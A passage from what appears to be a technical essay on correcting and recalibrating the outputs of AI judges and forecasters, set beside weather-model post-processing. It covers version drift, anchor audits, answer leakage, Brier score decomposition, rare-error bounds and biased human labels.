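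Reforecasts require a great deal of computing and storage. Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, call these requirements prohibitive and note that research on short training windows may cast doubt on the need for reforecasts. But they add that reforecasts greatly improve forecasts several weeks ahead and supply more examples of rare events. A 60-day window, for example, may contain no severe storms.

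Rerunning the check is much cheaper for AI graders and labelers because the human answers, which are the expensive part, stay valid. Grading 200 agent runs by hand takes about 157 hours at the 47 minutes a run that *OSReward* required. Once a team has done this, it can have a new judge grade the same runs and calculate the new judge's error rates the same day. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a call to a strong judge on a short text costs $0.00156, so rescoring 200 texts would cost about 31 cents. Agent runs with many screenshots would cost more. The team must have saved the full inputs as well as the old verdicts to rerun the check.

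Even labeled items can become misleading if a newer model was trained on them. Zhang and Yang tested whether AI judges could identify the research proposals they were scoring. Qwen 3.6 recognized 29% of them and Qwen 3.5 recognized 12%. The two versions' scores differed somewhat more on the recognized proposals, but these were also older and better, so recognition may not be the cause. A user can lower the risk by keeping the test items and their answers private.

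### Old forecasting questions leak their answers

A physics model that starts from the weather of 1 March 1995 has no information about 2 March, but a language model rerun on a question from last year may have learned the outcome in training. Alur and colleagues give the example of a 2023 benchmark that asks who will win the 2024 US presidential election. Each new generation of models is trained on later text, so a fixed set of questions becomes less useful over time. AI weather models have a milder form of this problem, since a rerun on years in the training archive may show smaller errors than forecasts of new weather.

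A model can also find the answer by searching. Suppose a user asks a model to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's stock will reach $190 by December. The model searches for an analysis of Google's stock price, and the search service returns an article mentioning that the stock passed $190. Telling the service to exclude articles published after July doesn't always prevent this, because the service may have the wrong date for a page or the publisher may have updated the page since.

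Alur and colleagues built an AI checker to flag such leaks in the AIA Forecaster's searches and examined 502 search records by hand. The checker flagged 16 of the 25 real leaks but also 65 clean records. They estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked information. Removing every flagged response raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50% on every question with at least five flags raised the score to 0.1166.

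Leakage therefore seems to have had little effect on the system's measured accuracy. But these checks did not test how leakage affects a correction, and that effect could be larger for a system with more leaks. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 95% chance. It already knows the outcomes of half of them, and those all happen. Of the other half, 85% happen. Overall, 92.5% of the events in the record happened, so the user makes almost no correction, although new forecasts of 95% will come true only 85% of the time.

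The safe approach is to use questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Alur and colleagues did this for a week in August 2025 with questions from a prediction market. On the 64 questions that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market's prices. The difference could easily be chance. With only 64 outcomes, the constant in a Platt correction would have a standard error of about 0.25, enough to move a forecast of 50% to 56%.

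They also compared 1,750 forecasts with prices in markets that were still open. A user could fit a provisional correction to such prices within days, but it would copy any bias in the market.

### Calculating the new correction from the change

Demaeyer and Vannitsem propose a way to update a correction without rerunning the new model on past dates. Their correction has the form α + βy, where y is the raw forecast. The slope β is the standard deviation of the observations divided by that of the forecasts, and α gives the corrected forecasts the same average as the observations.

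Suppose observed temperatures average 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 6, and the old model's forecasts average 8 with a standard deviation of 4. Then β is 1.5 and α is −2. If the developers can calculate that an update will raise the forecasts' average to 9 and their standard deviation to 5, β becomes 1.2 and α becomes −0.8. The old values would turn a forecast of 9 into 11.5 instead of 10.

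The calculation uses response theory, which predicts how a small change to a system's equations alters its average behaviour. The developers write the update as an extra term in the model's equations. They then use a linearized version of the old model to calculate how that term would have shifted each past forecast, and averaging these shifts gives the new mean and spread.

In a simplified model of the atmosphere, this calculation worked for forecasts up to about four days ahead, after which the correction no longer helped. The old coefficients failed completely, even though the model update was small. But 20 reforecasts with the updated model also gave good coefficients, so the calculation had no advantage in this test.

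Users of a closed AI model can't make this calculation, because it requires the model's internal equations and an exact description of what the vendor changed. It also works only if the change is small. Someone with the weights of both versions might attempt it, but it would be easier to run the new version on saved cases.

### Pinned versions and overlap periods

AI users can postpone an update by requesting a model by a dated name, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, instead of an alias. This is called pinning a version. The correction then usually remains usable until the vendor retires that version, although the vendor can still change how it runs the model. Zhang and Yang avoided that risk in their main tests by using open-weight judges and recording a code that identified the exact files. Users who pin a version also miss later improvements, as forecasters would if they froze a weather model.

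The user can't collect outputs from a version after the vendor retires it, so before then the user should run it several times on a fixed set of cases to measure its scores and how much they vary between runs. If the old and new versions are both available for a while, the user can also run them side by side on new cases, as the Canadian service did for six weeks in 2001.

When the old and new judges label the same items, people need to check only the items on which the judges disagree to learn how the number of errors has changed. If the judges disagree on 80 of 1,000 items, and the new judge is right on 60 of those and the old one on 20, the new judge makes 40 fewer errors per 1,000 items. The same 80 checks also show how sensitivity and specificity have changed, so the user can adjust the old error rates without further checking. This adjustment works only if the old rates were accurate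 for items like these.

### An audit before the switch

A user also needs to know whether the new judge is worth correcting. Zhang and Yang propose auditing it on an anchor set of proposals that people have already assessed. Their set has 48 proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary submissions. The audit checks for the three kinds of version change in order of severity and, with repeated runs, takes roughly 200 to 300 calls.

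| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores collapsed? | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed proposals differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other on the ranking less than either agrees with itself when rerun | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Recalibrate on the anchors |

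The researchers set the thresholds by convention and formalized them after seeing much of their data, so they needed a test on new models. They scored each anchor three times with each of two OpenAI snapshots, GPT-5.4 from 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from 23 April 2026, for a total of 288 calls. The newer version still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, but it was stricter. With a cut-off of 6 points, their decisions differed in 12.5% of cases. The audit therefore recommended recalibration.

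Zhang and Yang then had both versions score 220 other proposals. The versions disagreed on whether to pass 32.7% of them, a far higher rate than on the anchors. Converting the old scores to new ones with an isotonic regression fitted on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19.1%. Zhang and Yang had not preregistered this measure. The measure they had preregistered, agreement on the top 30%, did not change, because the conversion does not alter the order of the proposals. The improvement means only that the converted scores agreed better with GPT-5.5, which may be wrong about which proposals deserve to pass.

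The test used only the first and third thresholds. The second would probably have changed the audit's recommendation to rescoring the proposals or keeping the old judge. On the anchors, the rank agreement between single runs of the two versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between reruns of the same version. On the larger set, agreement was 0.66 between versions and 0.82 between two runs of GPT-5.5. A user who only needs an average could still recalibrate, but one who selects the best proposals should follow the stricter recommendation.

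About 24 anchors were enough to give the same diagnosis for working judges, provided the set included both sound and flawed items. When the researchers drew eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the draws did not allow the comparison. They advise checking a larger sample when a result is close to a threshold, as the 12.5% result was.

An audit of this size can't replace the correction. A specificity of 70% estimated from 12 flawed items has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a user could easily miss the change from 70% to 80% that made the earlier Rogan-Gladen correction eight points too low.

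### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Unannounced model changes require continuous checks. Suppose a company has an AI judge score its chatbot's answers, and the scores start to fall. Either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's method mixes anchors, a fixed set of answers already scored by humans, into the stream of new answers and has the current judge rescore them. A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores widens or narrows, the judge must have changed.

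The usual way to watch that gap is to run a significance test on a moving window after every new score. Each test may have only a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of tests. In Li's simulations, this practice raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing changed.

Li instead uses a kind of running bet. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each anchor the monitor multiplies the stake by

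1 + λ(q − g),

where g is the gap between the judge's score and the human one, rescaled so that 0.5 means no gap, q is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results. If the judge has not changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. With five kinds of score and a bet in each direction, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. If the judge becomes stricter by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, g might fall from 0.5 to 0.4. With λ at 1, each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.1, and it passes 100 after 49 anchors.

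A second monitor tracks the chatbot's scores. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes it to a change in the chatbot. If the monitor on the anchors also raises an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of answers afterwards, the method attributes both to a change in the judge.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers with real changes of judge. With 200 anchors and rescoring after every fifth answer, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and rescoring after every twentieth answer, it detected the switch in only four runs. On a second dataset of summaries, the larger setup detected it in 50 of 60 runs. It never attributed this change to the chatbot, but partly because the new judge was more lenient and the second monitor responds only to falling scores.

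Giving the same judge stricter instructions made the test harder because it also lowered the chatbot's scores. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 answers for confirmation from the anchors. In half of these runs the chatbot had also got worse, but Li still counts "judge" as correct because a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. The company would then have to correct the judge and assess the chatbot again. Having too few anchors can be worse than a late warning. In a test with an artificial change, the smaller anchor setup wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the chatbot.

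### Training updates to preserve old answers

Besides the penalty on new errors described earlier, vendors have other ways to keep an old version's correct answers. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The share of the old version's correct answers that flip is 1 minus the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) introduced the measurement of negative flips to language processing. It found flips even after very slight changes in training, and reduced them by training the new model partly to imitate the old one.

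Later methods apply at different stages of a model's development. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) mixes the weights of the old and new models, cutting negative flips to as little as a third while keeping the gain in accuracy. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on to bring a new language model closer to its predecessor, and *FlipGuard* (2024) limits flips while developers train a model on human preferences. Like the penalty, they all require access to the model's training or weights.

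A user who can still run the old version can also send it the cases that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested ways to find such cases in updates to small open-weight models. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text more often added useful information. No signal worked best for every update, and most require access to the models' internals. The approach also stops working once the vendor retires the old version.

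Compatible updates help people who rely on their own judgment more than people who rely on a formula. If the update that raised the judge's specificity from 70% to 80% introduced no new errors, it would be perfectly compatible, and a person who knew when to distrust the old judge would lose nothing by staying cautious. But the update still made the Rogan-Gladen correction out of date. A formula would stay valid only if the new version kept the old one's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

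### New cases and release dates

The two GPT snapshots that Zhang and Yang compared are dated seven weeks apart. ECMWF's first operational AI ensemble lasted a little over ten months. That is too short for a weather service to collect the 300 cases that Canada's equations need for each season. But the service passes the 30-case minimum within weeks and can blend or use a short window until the next change.

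To check an AI judge, one person working full time would need about four weeks to grade 200 new agent runs, which is more than half the time between the two snapshots. A team that already has 200 graded runs can test the new judge on them in a day and use human time to replace the runs that no longer resemble current work.

Corrections for forecasts are harder to keep current. If a user had started asking GPT-5.4 on its snapshot date about events three months away, the first outcomes would have arrived about six weeks after GPT-5.5's snapshot date. Questions that resolve within days would give faster results, but short-range errors may differ from long-range ones, as they do in weather models. A user who needs to correct long-range forecasts therefore has to keep using the older version long enough to learn its errors, or rely mostly on a correction from earlier versions and accept that it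 may be wrong.

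## What no correction of the outputs can recover

Some errors would remain even if the user knew the true answer to every past case and the system never changed. A correction rule gives the same result whenever it gets the same input. In *OSReward*, for example, a rule that uses only Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts can lower the user's confidence in each pass to 79%, but it can't identify which 114 passes are wrong.

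Information theory has a general form of this limit, the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a correction g uses only the output f(x), then

I(y; g(f(x))) ≤ I(y; f(x)),

so the corrected output can't contain more information about the true answer y than the raw output did. This holds however complicated g is. The two sides are equal when a reader could work back from the corrected output to the raw one, as with Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can lose information. In the earlier example it turned forecasts of 40% and 60% into the same 40%, after which nobody could tell the two groups apart.

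### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score mixes error that recalibration can remove with error that it can't. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let p_k be the probability stated in group k, w_k the group's share of all forecasts, q_k the share of its events that happened, and ȳ the share of all events that happened, or base rate. The average squared error within a group is

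q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k).

Recalibration replaces p_k with q_k, which removes the first part and leaves the second. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows step by step, averaging over the groups and rearranging the second part gives

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Murphy called these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination by how widely the groups' event frequencies spread around the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

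In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets each term as a difference between two scores. Reliability is the raw score minus the recalibrated score, which is how much recalibration improves the score. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, which is how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than forecasting the base rate every time.

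Suppose a model gives every event an 80% chance and half of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34. Correcting every forecast to 50% lowers the score to 0.25, which anyone could get by quoting the base rate. A second model gives a 90% chance to half the events, of which 70% happen, and a 70% chance to the other half, of which 30% happen.

| Model | Raw Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Corrected Brier score |
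|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 70% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if it scores better than always forecasting the base rate, which requires the resolution term to be larger than the reliability term. Neither model meets this condition before correction, and only the second meets it afterwards.

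The base rate can be too easy a benchmark. Siegert removed an average warm bias of 0.64 degrees from 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature, then recalibrated them. The recalibrated forecasts had an error of 0.136 degrees, measured with the continuous ranked probability score, compared with 0.22 for a forecast based on the average climate. But a simple forecast from the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18, and using it as the benchmark cuts the advantage by almost half. A user deciding whether an AI forecaster is worth its price should compare its corrected forecasts with the best forecast they could make without it.

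The decomposition can also make a correction look better than it is. If every forecast is a slightly different number, each group contains only one event. Replacing each forecast with its group's frequency then gives a perfect score on the recorded events but doesn't help with new ones. Siegert suggests using wider groups or a smooth curve, such as logistic regression.

### Why the ranking stays the same

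Platt scaling with a positive slope turns a higher stated probability into a higher corrected one, so it does not change the order of the cases. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 of 1,000 hypotheses and picks the ones to which a model gives the highest probabilities. It would pick the same 100 after the correction. The laboratory could use the corrected probabilities to estimate how many of the 100 are true, which might change its budget, but the correction would not help it pick better hypotheses.

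In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this on biological hypotheses, such as whether a given drug increases the activity of a given gene in one line of cancer cells. Each model read up to 16 related experimental results and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers applied Platt scaling to seven models, always fitting the curve on one half of the cases and testing it on the other. Three of the models were versions of Ibis0, which the researchers had made by training Qwen3 on 96,000 hypotheses with known answers. As in the X-ray experiment, discrimination is the chance that a model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one.

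| Model | Brier score, raw | Brier score, corrected | Discrimination, raw | Discrimination, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
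| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The four untrained models scored worse than that before correction and better after it. Correction hardly changed their discrimination, and the small changes arose because the two halves of the data were corrected with slightly different curves. For Claude Opus 5, the reliability term fell from 0.079 to 0.002 while the resolution term stayed at about 0.05. The corrected GPT-5.6-sol was about as well calibrated as the corrected classifier, but the classifier had a clearly better Brier score because training had made it better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

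The test's design explains part of these improvements. The researchers had balanced every dataset so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true, and the untrained models' probabilities were mostly too low, so the correction worked partly by supplying the base rate. Telling the models in the prompt to start from 50% also improved their calibration somewhat, though it reduced their discrimination.

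A correction can improve the ranking if it is allowed to reverse the order. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the resolution term ignores direction. A forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has the worst possible Brier score, 1, but also the highest possible resolution. Swapping the two numbers makes the forecasts perfect, because the output already contained the information. Such cases are rare, and a user should want strong evidence from new cases before reversing a system's ranking.

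### Adding information

The limit applies to whatever the correction takes as input, so a user can get past it by adding inputs. Tiwari and colleagues worked out how much a second forecast is worth. Let m be the forecast the user already has, f the new one, d = f − m the disagreement between them, and e = m − y the error of the existing forecast. The best combination moves from m towards f by the fraction

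λ = −E[de] / E[d²],

and lowers the Brier score by E[de]²/E[d²]. A new forecast that often disagrees is worth nothing in such a combination if its disagreements have no consistent relation to the existing forecast's errors.

Suppose a prediction market gives every question in a set a 70% chance, and 70% of the events happen, so recalibration can't improve its Brier score of 0.21. A language model gives half of the questions 55% and the rest 85%, and those events happen 67% and 73% of the time, respectively. The model alone scores about 0.224, worse than the market. With λ = 0.2, the user moves a fifth of the way from the market's forecast to the model's. The resulting forecasts of 67% and 73% match the observed frequencies and score 0.209.

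In Tiwari and colleagues' data, the language models got an average weight of 0.20 on the questions with the fewest traders or forecasters and 0.03 on those with the most. Large crowds may already have used most of the information the models had. The researchers also found that showing a model the outside forecast before it answered cut the value of combining the two by about half. A user who plans to combine forecasts should therefore get the model's forecast before showing it any other.

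Repeated runs of one system also add information, which is why averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts helped Yuan and colleagues but scaling a single forecast by √3 did not.

The main method in that study used the model's written reasoning. For each question, another model wrote several logically related questions, such as ones about the opposite outcome or a stricter version of the same event. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast each question separately. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read each group of about seven questions, along with the forecasts and reasoning, and produce new forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy, logical consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

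In an example from the paper, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, since every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, but the numbers alone don't show which. The forecaster's reasoning may show that they considered the candidate's support within the party for one forecast, and polls and the economy for the other. A reader can then use all of this evidence for both questions.

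| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, with related questions and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Trained model, with ten runs of the same question and reasoning | −8.9% |
| Simple average of ten runs | −6.6% |
| Smallest changes that make related forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Trained model, with related questions but no reasoning | −2.7% |

Without the reasoning, the trained model was no more accurate than an arithmetical adjustment that makes the probabilities add up. The related questions made the forecasts much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. The evidence that reading the reasoning works better than asking ten times is weaker, because the difference between 9.3% and 6.6% could be due to chance. Still, a user who keeps only the final probability loses information that a later correction could use, and saving the reasoning takes almost no effort.

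### When a correction becomes a second predictor

Yuan and colleagues' trained model makes its own forecast, and only its training keeps that forecast close to the original one. At some point, a system that makes its own forecasts is no longer correcting another system's. A user can test for this by removing the original output, refitting the rule and measuring how much accuracy it loses. By this test, about 70% of the improvement that Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator made to Qwen3 32B's forecasts came from information the calibrator extracted directly from the questions.

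There is no sharp boundary between correcting a system's outputs and adding a second predictor. MOS equations also use the date and the latest observation at the station, which would predict tomorrow's temperature fairly well without a weather model. The distinction still matters in practice, because a user who credits the whole improvement to the correction may keep paying for an AI system that contributes little to the result. A second predictor also needs far more data than a two-number curve, and it has its own systematic errors, so the user needs a paired record for it too. But it is less affected when a vendor updates the original system, to the extent that it doesn't rely on that system's output.

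### Errors too rare to appear in the record

A correction can't adjust for an error that the user has never seen. If a system fails at a rate r and the cases are independent, the chance of n checked cases without a failure is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

So 300 checked cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence. A company that processes 10,000 cases a week could have 100 failures a week even though its test found none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

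The approximation is good above about 30 cases and slightly too high below that. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluator, found no false alarms in 20 independent checks and reported an upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule would give 15%. Yuan and colleagues used the same calculation on the AI judge that approved their related questions. They found no mistakes in the 50 approved groups of each kind they reviewed, which still allowed an error rate of up to 5.8%.

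*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the exact requirement at 29 clean cases for an error-rate limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *OSReward* needed 47 minutes per agent run, and at that rate 2,995 checks would take about 2,300 hours. The cases must also come from the system's real work and be independent, so 300 runs of ten similar tasks provide much less assurance than 300 runs of different tasks.

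Even when users know that the error rate is below some low limit, they can't correct an error until they learn when it occurs, which takes several examples. If an error affects one output in 1,000, a user would have to check about 10,000 random outputs to see ten examples. Users can find rare errors faster by testing cases they expect to be hard, but the share of failures in such a test doesn't show how often the system fails in normal use.

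A user can also estimate how likely the next case is to show a new type of failure. A method that I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of cases checked. If 1,000 coding sessions include 12 types of failure that appeared only once, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results. Its test draws repeatedly from 4,961 recorded coding sessions, so the researchers can calculate the true chance of an unseen failure and compare the limit with it. A tester can use such a limit to decide whether to keep looking, but not to learn what the undiscovered failures are.

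### New kinds of input

All these limits rest on the assumption that future cases resemble the ones in the record. Suppose a company has checked an AI system's readings of 2,000 English invoices and found 2% of them wrong. When the first Japanese invoice arrives, the system produces a total in the usual format, and a correction that ignores language will assign it the same 2% error rate. The record contains no evidence that this rate applies to Japanese invoices. Even 29 correct readings of Japanese invoices would show only that the error rate for them is probably below 10%.

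Igoe and colleagues make the same point about their own recalibration, which a laboratory could not use for a new type of experiment until it had results to fit the curve to. They also trained versions of the Ibis0 classifier on two of their three kinds of biological data and tested them on the third. The new versions kept 58 to 86% of the full classifier's improvement in the reliability term, which measures how closely probabilities match actual frequencies, but essentially none of its improvement in resolution, which measures how well the probabilities separate true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may carry over less well to real data, where the share of true hypotheses can vary, because it was half in all three datasets.

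A user can at least notice when the record contains no cases like the current one, by recording the kind of input in each case and showing the number of similar past cases next to each corrected figure. This check can miss an unfamiliar case, for instance if a supplier changes what a column on its invoice means but keeps the same layout.

### When the output has no number to shift

If a temperature forecast is usually 3 degrees too warm, the user can subtract 3 degrees. No similar adjustment can fix a wrong proof, a faulty program or a summary that omits a fact. A user who knows that 30% of a system's proofs contain an error cannot use that figure to repair one. But the user can predict the chance that a particular output is wrong, and then decide whether to flag it, withhold it, check it or have it redone.

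The value of such a prediction depends on how well it separates faulty outputs from correct ones. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, of which 120 are faulty. Of the 1,000, 200 belong to a type that has failed 40% of the time in the past, and the other 800 to a type that has failed 5% of the time. Checking the 200 riskier programs finds 80 of the 120 faulty ones. A user who knew only the overall failure rate of 12% and checked 200 programs at random would find about 24.

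Calibration also matters because it helps the user decide which programs are worth checking. If a check takes one hour and always finds the fault, and an undetected fault loses the user ten hours, the user should check any program with more than a 10% chance of being faulty. Checking none of the 1,000 programs would then lose 1,200 hours, and checking all of them would take 1,000. Checking only the riskier type would take 200 hours and lose another 400 to the 40 faults that go undetected, for a total of 600. A user who knew only the overall fault rate of 12% would check everything.

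Many systems can state their own confidence, but a record of past performance may be a better guide. Tiwari and colleagues tried to predict which questions a language model would forecast better than the outside forecast. Predictions based on the models' past results were moderately accurate, scoring 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Predictions based on the models' stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50. This test concerned forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence about proofs or programs.

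Withholding risky outputs (abstaining) makes the rest more reliable. In the example, the 800 programs the user accepts have a 5% fault rate instead of 12%, but somebody still has to write the other 200. Abstaining therefore suits cases where a person can take over or where no answer is better than a wrong one.

Redoing the work helps if the error was random and the user can recognize a good result, for example by running tests on a program. If each attempt independently fails 40% of the time, three attempts will all fail only 6% of the time. But if the system always fails on 30% of the tasks and fails one time in seven on the rest, a single attempt still fails 40% of the time, and three attempts leave about 30% of the tasks unsolved. A different system or a person may do better on those tasks.

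Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing in the text shows that something is missing. A user can detect some of them by checking the summary against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gives the dose of each medicine in the patient's record. An AI labeler can answer these questions, and the user can correct for its average error with a human-checked sample to get a sound estimate of how often summaries leave out a dose. Somebody still has to go back to the record to restore a missing dose, and the list won't reveal missing facts that nobody thought to ask about.

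Checking also adds new cases to the paired record. A user who checks only the risky outputs should also check a small random sample of the others. Otherwise the record will never show that a type of output once considered safe has begun to fail.

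## When the truth is missing or the system adapts to the correction

Forecasters can check a weather model against thermometers, which don't share its errors, and correcting the model doesn't change the weather. Users of AI systems often lack both advantages. The people who supply the "true" answers can make the same mistakes as the AI, and the AI or its users may respond to the correction.

### Labels that share the AI's error

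Write y for the true value of a case, f for the AI's output and h for the human label that the user treats as the truth. Suppose that, on average,

f = y + b and h = y + c,

where b is the AI's bias and c is the human one. The user never sees y, so the correction they fit is the average of h − f, which is c − b. Adding it to the AI's output gives

(y + b) + (c − b) = y + c.

A correction fitted to biased human labels replaces the AI's bias with the human one. If the two biases are equal, the fitted correction is zero and the whole error remains. Collecting more labels only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In the earlier example, an AI judge passed 53% of agent runs when 43% had succeeded, largely because it accepted the agents' confident accounts. People who graded the runs from the same accounts might also pass 53%, and the user would conclude that the judge had no bias.

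High agreement between people and an AI judge can therefore be a bad sign. Suppose each misses 30 of 100 wrong answers. If they miss the same 30, they agree on every answer, and the judge seems to catch all the wrong answers when it really catches 70%. If their misses are independent, the judge marks wrong 49 of the 70 answers that people marked wrong, so the user correctly measures its catch rate as 70%. The judge also marks wrong 21 of the 30 answers that people missed, and these count as false alarms under the human labels. Rechecking those 21 disagreements would reveal the human errors, but when both miss the same answers, there are no disagreements to recheck.

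A user who knows how often people err can correct for errors in human labels too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which looked for wrong labels in image collections, tested its annotator on 30 images with known answers. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The paper therefore divided the observed share of wrong labels by 0.71, so an observed 20% would become 28%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to a person. The annotator judged only 14 wrong labels in the test, so the 71% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The method also assumes that wrong labels are as easy to spot in the test as in real use.

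People can also adopt the AI's errors while labeling. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some workers saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 and accepted many of them. The AI scored significantly higher against these workers' labels than against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions. The AI's tags were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from the human labels.

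The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster. On the main set of excerpts, workers with suggestions averaged 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those without, although they also had to rate the suggestions. These themes are open to interpretation, so some accepted tags may have been as good as the workers' own. Even so, the labels were no longer an independent check on the AI. As a safeguard, *WhoSaidIt* (2026) hid the model's answer until the annotator had recorded a first judgment.

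### Experts get answers wrong too

Developers test AI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had other experts recheck the questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle whether the remaining 689 were valid. Eight AI models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong.

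Many of the 1,143 revisions fixed ambiguous or incomplete questions rather than wrong answers from the experts. The rechecking used AI models' answers as evidence, though experts made the final decisions. The checkers were probably more likely to notice a wrong answer when the models' answers differed from it than when the models made the same mistake. If so, the gain in the models' scores is somewhat overstated.

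Wrong reference answers can make a correction harmful. If 10% of them are wrong, a model that is always right will score 90%, and recalibration will lower its justified confidence from 100% to 90%. Labeling the errors in an AI's reasoning can also be difficult. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested how well monitors find errors in AI models' physics reasoning. Physicists and AI models labeled the errors separately, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 42 of the 237 pieces of reasoning, including 16 of the 24 in the paper's "critical set."

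Sometimes experts can't agree on an answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) rechecked a test of AI agents that prepare data for analysis. An audit had flagged the reference answers for 30 columns as wrong, so three data engineers each followed the original instructions to work out those columns independently. Their results differed so much that the researchers dropped the columns instead of choosing new answers. A user could still fit a correction to one engineer's answers, but would only learn to predict what that engineer would answer.

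### An accurate record of the wrong thing

Many US health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year and used them as a stand-in for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the algorithm's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

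The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A user who compared the scores with the bills, even separately by race, would have found almost nothing to correct. But at the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

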